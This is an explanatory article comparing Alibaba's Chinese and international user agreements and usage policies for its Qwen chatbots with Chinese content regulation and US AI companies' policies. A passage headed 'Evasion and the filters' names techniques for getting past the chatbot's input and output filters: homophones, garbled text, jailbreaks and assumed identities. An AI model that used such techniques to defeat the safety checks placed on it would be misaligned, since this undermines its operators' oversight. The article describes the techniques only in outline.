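# Alibaba's User Agreements and Prohibited-Use Rules for Tongyi Qianwen and Qwen Chat

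## The services, their documents and the Chinese rules behind them

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops a family of large language models called Qwen and offers them to the public through two chatbots. One is an app and website for mainland China that began as Tongyi Qianwen, later became Tongyi, and has been called Qianwen since November 2025. The other is Qwen Chat, an international site at chat.qwen.ai. Each chatbot's terms include a list of things users may not ask it for, make with it or publish from it.

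The Chinese and international lists are not translations of each other. Alibaba took much of the Chinese list, in places word for word, from government regulation that covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Alibaba also revises and renames its documents, so a statement about "Qwen's terms" is unclear unless it names the document and its date.

### Three names for one app

Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, unveiled Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 as a model for businesses. According to AAP's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Model to Support Enterprises' Intelligence Transformation*, which reproduces the company's press release, the model was open to enterprise customers in China for beta testing. On the same day, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI, the German broadcaster DW reported. Under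 the draft, companies would have to submit their products for a security assessment before public release.

Ordinary users waited five months, until Alibaba opened the model to the public on 13 September 2023 after the authorities had approved its registration, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). It is less certain when the phone app appeared. Longport's *Alibaba is entering the competition for the AI super traffic entrance* gives September 2023, while a timeline attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Renames AI App to Stand Out in China's Crowded Chatbot Market* (2025), which Caixin labels as AI-generated, gives October. Alibaba's own material gives only a latest possible date, 31 October, when the company announced version 2.0 of the model (Alibaba, 2023). *Alibaba Cloud Releases LLM Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 and Industry-specific Models*, on the company's news site Alizila,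 mentions public access through a website and a mobile app.

The first renaming, from Tongyi Qianwen to Tongyi, plausibly happened in May 2024, but the only source for that date is the same AI-generated timeline. Alibaba's user agreement shows the shorter name in use by March 2025. The model itself kept the longer name; *Alibaba Cloud Upgrades Tongyi Qianwen to Take on GPT-4 Turbo* (Chen, 2024) reported the release of Tongyi Qianwen 2.5 on 9 May 2024.

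The second renaming came on 17 November 2025, when Alibaba began the public beta of what it calls in English the "Qwen App". Alibaba (2025) reports 10 million downloads in the first week. The company's launch article, by Gabbie Fu, presents the app as a new product and never mentions Tongyi. But Bloomberg's *Alibaba Preps Big Revamp of Flagship AI App to Rival ChatGPT* (2025) had reported four days before the beta began that Alibaba would update the existing Tongyi apps and rename them, and Fan (2025), in *Alibaba launches new app to take OpenAI*, called the result an "upgraded and renamed version" of Tongyi.

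Alibaba's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, a notice about the Qianwen app's official filings, supports the journalists' account. It shows that the app's registration still bears the name Tongyi and the date 12 May 2025, so for regulatory purposes Qianwen is Tongyi renamed. The "Qwen App" of November 2025 is a different service from Qwen Chat, despite the similar English name. It was for users in China, with an international version to follow.

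### Four documents

Four texts matter most, two in Chinese and two in English. Tongyi's *通义用户服务协议* (2025), the Tongyi User Service Agreement, is the contract for the app when it was called Tongyi, before it was renamed Qianwen. Alibaba's *使用政策* (2025), literally "usage policy", dates from a month after the renaming. The English texts are the terms of service for Qwen Chat and a policy for Alibaba's "AI products and services" in general.

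| Document | Date | Language | Audience | Contracting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi agreement | Updated 21 March 2025, effective 28 March 2025 | Chinese | Tongyi users, mainly adults | Shanghai Zhixin Puhui Technology (上海智信普惠科技有限公司) |
| Qianwen usage policy | Effective 13 December 2025 | Chinese | Qianwen users | None named |
| Qwen Chat terms | As they stood in 2025; exact date unknown | English | Users of chat.qwen.ai | Unknown |
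| English Usage Policy | Undated; web address numbered March 2026 | English | Users of Alibaba's "AI products and services" | Unknown |

The March 2026 number in the last row is weak evidence of when the English policy's current text was written. The Tongyi agreement has a web address numbered October 2023, but its text is from March 2025, so Alibaba evidently replaces the text and keeps the address. The English policy's text may therefore be later than March 2026.

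The company missing from the second row, the user's counterparty under the Qianwen name, is probably still Shanghai Zhixin Puhui. It signs the Tongyi agreement, and the filing notice lists it as the company that registered the app. On paper, the model belongs to a different company. An Alibaba research company in Hangzhou, part of the group's DAMO Academy, made the filing for Tongyi Qianwen.

It is less clear which terms apply to Qwen Chat. The *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding tool, directs people who log in with a qwen.ai account to "Qwen Terms of Service" on that site, so the 2025 text at chat.qwen.ai may have been replaced. The customer agreement that Qwen Cloud (2026) updated on 27 August 2026 covers a separate service, and the contracting company depends on where the customer lives. Alibaba Group's corporate site also has an undated English page,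 *Model Governance*, that lists "Prohibited Uses of Qwen". That page has no acceptance clause and names no contracting party, so it is better evidence of the company's stated position than of what any user has agreed to.

The Tongyi agreement is a contract that users enter by clicking to accept, and it is broader than a usage policy. One of its fourteen chapters sets rules on conduct. The agreement also covers the software licence, accounts, ownership of inputs and outputs, liability and termination. Chinese law governs it, and disputes that the parties cannot settle go to the courts where the company has its seat. The company can claim compensation for losses caused by a user's conduct, including legal fees and damage to its reputation.

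The Qianwen usage policy has almost none of these provisions. It is a few pages of instructions, with examples of prompts to avoid, such as a request for a song in a particular person's voice. It specifies no governing law or court and includes no claim for damages. The sanction is loss of access. Alibaba reserves the right to suspend an account or refuse it service, and users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

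A usage policy is usually tied to a contract by a clause in that contract. In the Tongyi agreement, clause 11.1 makes a violation of Tongyi's "product rules" a breach of the agreement. The December 2025 policy looks like one of these product rules, although its text doesn't mention an agreement.

### The Interim Measures

The main Chinese regulation is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), in English the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The regulator issued it with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August, four weeks before Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen to the public. The article numbers below follow the text as issued and may have changed if the text was later amended.

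Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Coverage therefore depends on where the audience is, whatever the provider's nationality. A foreign chatbot open to mainland users is covered, and Article 20 allows the regulator to have it blocked. A Chinese company's service for users abroad is not covered unless the company also offers it to the public in mainland China. On that reading, the Interim Measures govern the Qianwen app but not Qwen Chat, which largely explains why Alibaba keeps two sets of terms.

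Article 4 contains the content bans and binds both users and providers. Both must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic and political virtues. They may not generate content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, or incites separatism. The same paragraph covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else prohibited by law. Other paragraphs protect intellectual property, reputation, likeness and privacy, and require providers to prevent discrimination in their training data and algorithms on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health.

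Several duties in the Interim Measures shape the user documents directly.

- **An agreement with users.** Under Article 9, a provider must sign a service agreement with the people who register, setting out the rights and duties of each side. The Tongyi agreement thus exists partly because the law requires it.
- **Intended users and purposes.** Article 10 obliges a provider to publish whom the service is for, on what occasions and for what uses. Clause 2 of the Tongyi agreement does this: the service is mainly for adults, minors need a guardian's consent and company, and the permitted purposes are personal ones such as study, research, daily life and entertainment.
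- **Action on illegal use.** Article 14 deals with content and conduct separately. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a user engaged in illegal activity must warn, restrict, suspend or cut off that user, keep the records and report.
- **Complaints.** Article 15 calls for an easy way to complain, with a published procedure and published time limits for a reply.

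Alibaba's texts do not fully match these duties. The Tongyi agreement provides an in-app route and an email address for complaints and commits Alibaba to handling them promptly, but neither it nor the Qianwen usage policy sets a time limit. Alibaba may publish the deadlines elsewhere.

Article 14 requires the provider to report to the authorities, but the agreement presents reporting as something the company *may* do. Clause 6.5 adds that the company's right to deal with illegal content creates no obligation or promise on its part. A user who reads only the agreement would therefore take reporting to be optional.

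A provider that breaks the Interim Measures faces penalties under the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn the provider or order it to correct the violation, and in serious cases suspend the service. Article 17 also requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms.

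### Illegal and undesirable information

Article 9 of the Interim Measures also gives a provider the responsibility of a "producer of online information content". The term comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), or Content Provisions, in force since 1 March 2020. The regulator wrote the Content Provisions with posts, videos, news pages and comment threads in mind. Applying the term to chatbots makes their operators responsible for the output, roughly as a publisher is responsible for its articles.

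The Content Provisions, again in their original text, sort bad content into two classes. Article 6 lists eleven kinds of illegal information that a producer may not make, copy or publish. They include opposition to the basic principles of the constitution, the leaking of state secrets, the defamation of national heroes and martyrs, rumours, pornography, gambling and insults. Article 7 lists nine kinds of undesirable information, including exaggerated headlines, gossip about scandals, "improper" comment on disasters, sexual innuendo, gore and vulgarity. A producer has a weaker duty for this second class, and must take measures to "prevent and resist" it.

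The regulation makes the same distinction for platforms and users. Platforms may not spread illegal information. They must guard against undesirable information and may not show it in prominent places such as home pages, pop-ups and lists of trending topics. Users may not post illegal information and should resist undesirable information. Article 34 requires platforms to act against producers of illegal information, with measures up to closing the account, but there is no equivalent requirement for the undesirable information covered by Article 7. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Article 10 requires a platform that discovers either kind of content to deal with it immediately and report it.

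Both lists end with a catch-all, and several items in Article 7 depend on taste. The regulation doesn't define when a comment on an earthquake becomes improper or a joke becomes vulgar. A company responsible for millions of generated replies has an obvious reason to prohibit borderline content. Alibaba's Tongyi agreement does this by turning the softer duty on undesirable information into an outright prohibition for users.

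Article 15 of the Content Provisions also requires platforms to publish their management rules and improve their user agreements. Platforms were therefore writing state content categories into private contracts before the chatbots existed.

### The security standard

Neither regulation contains numbers, which come instead from a national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. The Chinese authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, alongside Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, dated 28 May 2026, of the final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). This is easy to confuse with CSET's earlier translation of a draft from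 May 2024.

The standard sets numerical limits on the two classes of bad content. If a sample from a data source contains more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" information (CSET's translation of the same Chinese terms), the provider may not use that source for training. At least 90 percent of sampled output must be free of all 31 risks listed in an appendix. That threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so filters do not help a provider reach it. Alibaba's filing notice describes two filters in the Chinese app. The first checks the user's input, and if the input fails, the app returns a stock safe reply without generating anything. The second checks the output before the user sees it.

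The rules also require a service to decline questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. A chatbot that refuses too much therefore also breaks the rules, at least on paper.

Under the standard, providers must use the service agreement to inform users of the intellectual-property risks of generated content and to agree with them on each side's responsibilities. They should also keep records of users' authorisation before training on their input. The Tongyi agreement, which predates the standard by a month, already has the user authorise the use of de-identified content to improve the service. The Qianwen usage policy, which took effect six weeks after the standard, opens with intellectual property and returns to it at length. The timing suggests a connection, though Alibaba does not state one.

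The standard's force is debatable. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release models so fast. But the drafters intended it to support the filing and registration of AI services, a process that a consumer chatbot such as Qianwen has to go through.

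## What the Chinese Tongyi and Qianwen rules forbid

Clause 7.3 of the Tongyi agreement contains three lists of content that users may not make, copy or publish: eleven kinds of illegal information, nine kinds of undesirable information, and nine more kinds that Alibaba added. Alibaba copied the first two lists word for word, in the same order, from the Chinese text of Articles 6 and 7 of the Content Provisions. The table paraphrases them.

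| Item | Illegal information (clause 7.3.1, Article 6) | Undesirable information (clause 7.3.2, Article 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposing the basic principles of the constitution | Exaggerated headlines that badly misrepresent the content |
| 2 | Endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power, undermining national unity | Hyping gossip, scandals and misdeeds |
| 3 | Harming the nation's honour and interests | Improper comment on natural disasters and major accidents |
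| 4 | Distorting or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs, or defaming them | Sexual innuendo |
| 5 | Promoting or inciting terrorism or extremism | Gore, horror and cruelty that cause distress |
| 6 | Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination | Inciting discrimination against groups or regions |
| 7 | Undermining state religious policy, promoting cults and "feudal superstition" | Vulgar or kitsch content |
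| 8 | Spreading rumours and disrupting economic and social order | Content that could lead minors into unsafe or antisocial acts or bad habits |
| 9 | Obscenity, gambling, violence, murder, terror, or abetting crime | Anything else that harms the "online ecology" |
| 10 | Insulting or defaming others, or violating their privacy and other rights | |
| 11 | Anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit | |

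The only change of substance is the outright ban on undesirable information, which Alibaba made by opening the second list with "you may not". Someone who has Tongyi write a wildly misleading headline therefore breaks the contract. (Readers who look up the regulation in English will find other names for this class. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), a translation of the same text, has "adverse information".)

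The agreement doesn't define any of the twenty items. For example, "feudal superstition" is an official phrase for practices such as fortune-telling, but a user who wants a horoscope can't tell from the agreement whether asking for one is forbidden.

The opening sentence of clause 7.3 is also partly borrowed. It requires users to respect public order and good morals, and not to harm national interests, public interests or other people's rights. These requirements come from Article 4 of the Content Provisions, but the sentence names only the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on internet information services and the Interim Measures. Alibaba mentions the Content Provisions later, in a clause about labelling synthetic audio and video.

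The items listed in the contract come from the older regulation, and the AI regulation contributed much less of the wording. Article 4 of the Interim Measures refers to core socialist values, the overthrow of the socialist system and damage to the country's image, but none of these phrases appears in clause 7.3. Users are still bound by Article 4, because the clause requires them to obey the Interim Measures.

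These verbs fit a chatbot awkwardly. "Make" (制作) plausibly covers an essay that a user has Tongyi write, but much less clearly covers a private question about a sensitive subject, which the user neither copies nor publishes.

### The company's own additions

Alibaba probably adapted several of the nine items in clause 7.3.3 from the terms of some other kind of website. Users may not forge titles so that content seems to come from Tongyi, transmit confidential documents by email or other means, or send junk mail, although Tongyi is not an email service. A separate item covers advertising and excessive marketing.

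Other additions are more relevant to generated content. Users may not share people's identifying details without their explicit consent, or secretly photograph or record them. They may not harm minors, or publish violence, self-harm or dangerous stunts, including performances with knives. One item prohibits posting meaningless text and using combinations of characters to get past automated review. The last item is a catch-all that covers violations of "policies" and public morals as well as the law, and anything that interferes with Tongyi's normal operation.

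A different clause, 7.2.4, covers criminal activity, including drug sales, money laundering, fraud, gambling and teaching people how to commit crimes. It extends to activity that is only *possibly* illegal, and the company reserves the right to decide. The clause is carelessly drafted, because its opening words, "without the written permission of the Tongyi company", apply to every item in the list. Read literally, it prohibits fraud only when the company has not given written permission.

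### Users, purposes and complaints

Clauses 2.1 and 2.2, on intended users and purposes, carry out part of Article 10 of the Interim Measures. That article also requires a provider to guide users towards a rational understanding of AI and to keep minors from becoming dependent on it. Much of the agreement's cautionary text is meant to promote that understanding. It warns that answers may be wrong even when Tongyi lists its sources, and tells users not to rely on output about a person for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those on credit, hiring, housing or medical care. A long paragraph states that replies from Tongyi's health-advice agent are not a diagnosis or a prescription.

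The agreement reproduces a national code of online conduct for young people, under which they should not meet online friends casually or lose themselves in virtual worlds. The next clause, 9.3, is less protective, because anyone who posts material featuring a minor thereby agrees that Tongyi may display the child's information, image and voice. Alibaba gives children under 14 more protection in *千问产品儿童个人信息保护规则* (2025), the Qianwen app's rules on children's data, which took effect on 18 November 2025. It promises to keep their data strictly confidential and to share it externally only with a guardian's explicit authorisation.

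Clause 7.3.5 provides the complaints channel that Article 15 requires. It covers generated output as well as other users' conduct, so a user can complain about defamation by the chatbot. It also covers complaints about copyright, likeness and personal information.

### Commercial use, rival models and testing

The agreement bars commercial use in three clauses. Clause 2.2 forbids using the service or its output commercially without the company's permission, clause 4.1.2 forbids running the software for business purposes, and clause 7.2.4 forbids using the service for any commercial purpose "or for the benefit of any third party". Alibaba is very unlikely to intend it, but that last phrase would prohibit using the service to draft a letter for a neighbour, because the text makes no exception for favours.

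Clause 7.2.2 prohibits using Tongyi or anything it generates to develop competing products and models. This covers distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The clause then adds "including developing or training any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithm or model", which can be read either as examples of competing products or as a ban on training any model. Under the second reading, a student who trains a small spam classifier on Tongyi's output breaches the clause. Written permission would allow the use under either reading.

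The agreement restricts outside testing and has no exemption for academic or safety research. Without written permission, users may not connect to the service with automated programs, probe it for weaknesses or try to get around its security functions. They also may not collect, analyse or publish data on its users' behaviour or its operations. A researcher who uses a script to send the app thousands of questions to see what it refuses would breach the ban on automated access.

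### Who owns the output

Under clause 10.3, as between the user and the company and as far as the law allows, the user holds the rights in the output, "if any". That phrase leaves open whether generated text or pictures attract copyright at all. Because of the commercial ban, a user may own a picture and still need the company's permission to sell it.

Inputs still belong to the user or the original rights holder. The company has a licence to use both inputs and outputs to improve the service, comply with regulation, enforce its rules and keep the service secure, provided that it encrypts the material and de-identifies it strictly enough that nobody can recognise a particular person.

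The agreement offers no way to refuse this use, but Alibaba's notice about the Qianwen app's filings does. In the notice, Alibaba states more directly that it may train its models on what users type and what the app replies, and that anyone who objects can contact the company.

### Sanctions

If a user posts prohibited content, the company can delete or block it at once, and suspend or close the account. It can also act on conduct outside Tongyi that affects the service or its users. Clause 11.2.4 allows it to suspend or cancel all of a person's accounts for a violation on one of them. It can treat several accounts as one user's if it concludes the same person controls them.

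The rules of proof favour the company. Clause 11.1 lets it infer a breach from a user's personal information and behavioural data. If the data looks abnormal, the user has the right to supply evidence and a reasonable explanation. If they do not, the company will treat the anomaly as a breach. The agreement sets out no separate appeal against a sanction.

For breaches of law, clause 11.2.3 allows the company to report the user to the authorities and submit usage records "and other information". The clause does not require de-identification, which is a condition for using data to improve the service. The records can probably be traced to a real person, because users log in with a phone number or through an account on Taobao (the group's shopping site) or Alipay (its affiliated payment service), and must guarantee that any such account has real-name registration.

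### The Qianwen usage policy

The Qianwen usage policy of December 2025 is easier to read, partly because it regulates prompts and gives examples. Users should not paste in a particular novel or song lyric, or write a prompt designed to produce something close to it. Risky requests include imitating a real person's voice, illustrating a named company's character, and creating a picture of a T-shirt with a brand's logo.

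The policy then lists eight kinds of content that users may not generate or spread. Four would be familiar from an American AI company's policy:

- intimate images made without consent
- encouragement of self-harm
- help with illegal activity, such as instructions for making controlled substances
- use of personal or biometric data without consent

The other four are also taken word for word, from Article 7 of the Content Provisions: sexual innuendo, improper comment on disasters, incitement to discrimination, and content that could lead minors astray. Alibaba left out Article 7's items on misleading headlines, gossip, gore and vulgarity, as well as its catch-all.

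The policy names none of the eleven kinds of illegal information and contains nothing specific about national security, subversion, or heroes and martyrs. The bans still apply, because the policy forbids users to break the law in any other way or to pass on output that contains illegal information. But a user would not learn from this policy alone that Chinese law protects the reputation of revolutionary martyrs.

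The rule on sharing output is very broad in another way. It applies whenever a user publishes a result or merely tells a third party about it, and it forbids sharing anything "inappropriate" that might cause that person discomfort.

The policy permits the use of output in decisions about credit, hiring or medical care if a human has reviewed it, an exception the March agreement doesn't have. But it adds that people without the relevant qualification may not use Qianwen to give advice that only a professional, such as a lawyer or doctor, may give.

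The policy requires users who post AI-generated material on platforms such as Douyin, Kuaishou or Xiaohongshu to declare it and apply the platform's own label. The March agreement required prominent labels only on synthetic audio and video. The policy is much milder about passing off AI content as entirely human work, which the company "does not encourage". The filing notice also prohibits deleting, altering or hiding the marks that Alibaba puts on generated content.

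Users can report suspected violations in the app or by email. The right to appeal is an improvement on the Tongyi agreement, but the company promises only to do its best to correct mistakes, and the policy does not identify who decides.

### Evasion and the filters

The Qianwen policy devotes a paragraph to evasion, which the Tongyi agreement covered in half a line about combinations of characters. Users may not disguise improper or illegal requests with variant spellings, garbled text, stray symbols or homophones. In Chinese, a writer can often replace a blocked word with different characters that sound the same. The policy also bans jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions), assumed identities, "reverse inducement" and any other manipulation that defeats the safety system. It describes the conduct as "malicious", which might exclude good-faith research, but it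 contains no explicit exemption for researchers.

These are the techniques a user would need to get past the input and output filters described in Alibaba's filing notice. According to the notice, every new message goes through both filters again. The input may be text, code, an image, audio, video or an office document. The notice does not explain what the user sees when the *output* fails.

The notice also gives no categories, thresholds or error rates. A user who receives the stock reply to a blocked input therefore cannot work out which rule the question broke, if any, or whether the company will count the attempt as a violation. Alibaba mentions "necessary" human review in addition to the automatic filters. It concedes that false or biased content can still get through and that malicious prompts may draw out replies at odds with the company's views. Because the notice is the company's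 own short description, it is good evidence that the filters exist but not of what they block.

### Can users sell what they make?

The Qianwen policy treats commercial use as normal. It says that personal and family use of generated material usually falls within an exception to copyright. Users who publish the material or use it for profit, for instance in advertising, publishing or products, must check that it does not infringe anyone's rights, and Alibaba recommends that they get legal advice. The policy does not mention asking the company for permission, which the March agreement requires.

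The two texts are compatible if the policy only assigns responsibility for copyright without removing the need for permission. Alibaba may instead have dropped the ban when it renamed the app. The policy's greeting suggests this, since it offers Qianwen for "life and work", while the March agreement listed only personal purposes.

A user agreement under the Qianwen name would settle the question, but none has been found. One probably exists, since the rules on children's data show that Alibaba was reissuing documents for Qianwen by November 2025, and those rules name the same Shanghai company that signed the Tongyi agreement. No 2026 version for the consumer app has been found either; the August 2026 customer agreement from Qwen Cloud covers a different service. Until a newer text appears, anyone selling Qianwen's output can most safely assume that the permission requirement still applies.

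*通义灵码服务协议* (2024), the agreement for Alibaba's coding assistant Tongyi Lingma, forbids reselling the service but explicitly allows commercial use of its code completion and programming answers. Because Alibaba has written such an exception before, the Qianwen policy's silence is weak evidence of permission.

### The agreements of 2024

The original 2023 user agreement for Tongyi Qianwen has not been found, so nobody can trace the consumer rules clause by clause from the launch. The nearest text is *通义法睿大模型能力测试规则*, a set of rules for people testing Tongyi Farui, Alibaba's legal assistant. It is undated, but its web address includes a number for October 2023. Its rules for users begin with hacking and data theft, and a different company issued it, so it is poor evidence of what the consumer contract prohibited.

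The agreements for two sister products from mid-2024 are better evidence of Alibaba's earlier drafting. The Lingma agreement, updated on 14 June, and *通义法睿服务协议* (2024), the Tongyi Farui agreement in force from 6 June, share a list of eight prohibited kinds of information. Users may not upload or spread such information or induce the model to generate it, so these contracts cover prompts more clearly than the later Tongyi agreement does. The list starts with political propaganda and news that violate state rules, followed by information "concerning national security and defence interests" (涉及国家安全和国防利益).

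"Concerning" is far broader than "endangering", the word used in the Content Provisions and the 2025 Tongyi agreement. Read literally, the contract prohibits a law student from having Farui, a product built to answer legal questions, explain the penalties for espionage, because the answer would be information that concerns national security. Alibaba probably did not draft the list with Farui in mind. The list also covers private game servers and cheating software, which have little to do with legal research, and the same opening items appear in *磐曦智创服务协议与隐私政策* (2024), the January terms of a third product from the same Hangzhou company.

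The 2025 text is narrower on this point than the 2024 texts. This does not show that Alibaba relaxed the chatbot's rules, because the chatbot's own 2024 terms are missing and its contracting company is different.

Under the Farui and Lingma agreements, the company *will* keep records and report to the internet regulator if a user illegally fabricates or spreads false information, whereas under the Tongyi agreement it only "may" do so. Farui's terms also give the company far broader rights over user content, including a worldwide, permanent and free licence, which it can pass on to others, to use everything that users upload or generate to improve its models and services. The company may also use material that users enter and spread through the service for marketing and academic research. The clause does not require de-identification, although users of a legal assistant may well be uploading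 contracts and case files.

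## The Qwen Chat terms and how they differ from the Chinese rules

Alibaba wrote the Qwen Chat terms in English for an international audience and copied nothing from the Content Provisions into their rules on conduct. The fullest public record of the 2025 version is the *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models issued in December 2025. The report reproduces the clauses on age, conduct, content and prompts, but no clause on governing law.

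Qwen Chat users must be at least 18, or older where the local age of majority is higher, but a 17-year-old can use the Chinese app with a guardian's consent.

### Eleven forbidden acts

Five of the eleven acts involve taking something out of the service. Users may not:

- reverse-engineer the model or try to work out its training data or weights
- interact with the service, or download from it, by automated means
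- scrape, mine or distil its content, even by hand
- build an index of a significant part of it
- use its content to develop a product that competes with Qwen Chat or is "similar in functionality"

The student's spam classifier, which might breach the Tongyi agreement, is slightly less likely to breach the Qwen Chat terms because it does not resemble a chatbot. But training it on Qwen Chat's answers could still count as distillation.

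The terms also ban probing the service's security, jailbreaking it, and disrupting it or other people's use of it. These bans and the ban on automation have no exception for research.

Users also may not break the law, infringe other people's rights, or use the service to gain unauthorised access to a system or to "deceive any person". Read literally, the last rule forbids even harmless deception, such as using Qwen Chat to invent an excuse that keeps a surprise party secret.

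The eleventh prohibited act is a catch-all covering conduct that Alibaba "reasonably" believes exposes the company, its users, its affiliates or anyone else to liability or harm, including harm to reputation. Alibaba's affiliates include companies in mainland China, so a conversation that is lawful where the user lives could in principle breach the terms because it exposes Alibaba to liability or harm in China.

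### Nine content rules

The terms then list nine rules on content, shortened here:

1. Do not compromise critical infrastructure or national security.
2. Do not generate any content for political campaigns.
3. Do not incite or promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour.
4. Do not submit or create sexually explicit or suggestive content, or visually shocking or disturbing content.
5. Do not compromise children's safety.
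6. Do not compromise someone's privacy or identity.
7. Do not submit or create content that is "inherently disrespectful", aggressive, hateful or abusive.
8. Do not spread misinformation.
9. Do not carry out activities that may significantly affect other people's safety, wellbeing or rights, such as tailored legal, medical or financial advice.

Much of this list resembles the policies of American AI companies. "Do Not Compromise Children's Safety" and "Do Not Compromise Someone's Privacy or Identity" are headings in the usage policy Anthropic published in 2024, and the ninth rule closely follows a passage in OpenAI's January 2024 policy. Alibaba seems to have borrowed from its competitors' policies when writing rules for foreign users, much as it borrowed from the regulator when writing rules for Chinese users.

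Anthropic's policy also has a heading on critical infrastructure, but the heading does not mention national security, so Alibaba probably added those words. The Qwen Chat terms do not specify which nation, and it could be the user's country, the contracting company's country, China, or any country. In the Tongyi agreement, the nation is obviously China, because the phrase comes from a Chinese regulation and appears beside state secrets and national unity.

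Whose national security the Qwen Chat rule protects hardly matters for sabotage or hacking, which the first half of the rule suggests, but it does matter for speech. An essay in favour of Taiwan's formal independence would very likely violate the Chinese ban on undermining national unity, but it would violate the Qwen Chat rule only if "national security" includes China's and an essay can "compromise" it. The ordinary meaning of "compromise" suggests that it can't, and courts in many countries read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. But few people would sue over a free chatbot account, so in practice Alibaba decides what the rule means.

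The ban on campaign content is clearer. It covers "any" content for any candidate or party in any country, even if the content is accurate. A journalist could still ask for a summary of a manifesto, since the summary would not be written for the campaign. The terms do not define a political campaign, so it's unclear whether the ban covers a petition for a cycle lane or a trade union vote.

Several of the other rules depend on taste. Those against "suggestive", "disturbing" and "disrespectful" content are no easier to apply than the Chinese bans on sexual innuendo and vulgarity.

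### Promises about prompts

Unlike the Tongyi agreement, the Qwen Chat terms clearly cover private questions, because users make nine promises about their prompts. No part of a prompt may be offensive "in any way", pornographic, profane, defamatory, inaccurate, confidential or proprietary. Prompts may not contain malicious code or prompt injections (instructions meant to get around the system's controls), or expose Alibaba or its users to harm or liability.

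Ordinary users surely break these promises constantly. Someone who pastes in a false rumour to ask whether it is true has submitted a false statement, and an employee who asks for a summary of an internal memo has submitted a confidential document. Yet the App Store's *Qwen Chat* page advertises the product as an "office helper". Alibaba probably wants the promises mainly to shift liability to users, but they also give it grounds to act against almost anyone.

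It is harder to assess the promise that prompts will meet all requirements that apply to content published on the internet, including codes of practice from "competent government authorities". The terms thus apply publishing rules to text that the user may never publish. Again, they do not identify the government. The phrase most naturally refers to whichever authorities have jurisdiction over the user or the service, which for someone in mainland China would include the Cyberspace Administration.

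### The company and the governing law

The company that contracts with Qwen Chat users is probably Alibaba Cloud (Singapore) Private Limited. The App Store lists it as the app's provider, and it is the default contracting party in Qwen Cloud's customer agreement. Neither source proves that it is the party to the Qwen Chat terms, since an app's provider can differ from the company that contracts with its users. The governing law is unknown, though Singapore law would be a reasonable guess.

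The product's name may also have changed. AppBrain's *Qwen Studio* (2026), an app-tracker page dated June 2026, lists an Android app by that name from Alibaba Cloud, with a description that nearly matches the App Store's text for Qwen Chat. Apple's listing has an 18+ age rating, as the terms would suggest, while AppBrain gives the Android app's rating as "Everyone".

Qwen Code's notice mentions separate "Qwen Terms of Service", which could be the text that Stanford quoted or a second contract. They may not be a later replacement, because a 2025 version of the notice already referred to them.

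### The English Usage Policy

The Qwen Chat terms make compliance with a separate "Usage Policy" a continuing condition of access, probably meaning Alibaba's undated English *Usage Policy*. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Qwen usage policy on the qwen.ai site and dates it to 2025. The categories it lists from that policy, such as high-risk uses, platform abuse and protection of minors, match the headings of the undated text, so much of the English policy was probably in place in 2025, before the March 2026 date indicated by the number in its web address.

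The first two headings of Qwen Chat's usage policy, "Universal Usage Standards" and "High-Risk Use Case Requirements", also appear in Anthropic's policy. Many of the bans are familiar, including those on child sexual abuse material, terrorism, fraud, human trafficking, weapons, drugs and jailbreaking. The policy has no rule on national security or political campaigns. Its closest rules are bans on interfering with critical systems, including voting machines, and on disinformation and conspiracy theories.

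The policy also forbids users from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the law permits it. Alibaba's phrasing closely follows Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems for this purpose except for medical or safety reasons. Neither the Tongyi agreement nor the Qianwen usage policy has an equivalent rule.

The policy is more lenient than the Qwen Chat terms in some places. It allows users under 18 with parental consent, and it allows tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified professional reviews it. The ninth content rule in the terms has no such exception for advice, so a solicitor who uses Qwen Chat to draft advice for a client breaches the terms even if they check every line. Because the terms require users to follow both documents, the stricter rule presumably applies.

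The policy is stricter about education. It forbids plagiarism, cheating and ghostwriting, while the App Store page offers help from Qwen Chat with "essays, or academic papers". The two are compatible if the user wants help with a draft, but the policy does not define when help becomes ghostwriting.

Alibaba enforces the policy through automated systems, human review and user reports. It may ask for corrective action, issue a warning, remove content, restrict an account or take legal action. Unlike the Qianwen usage policy, the English one gives users no right to appeal.

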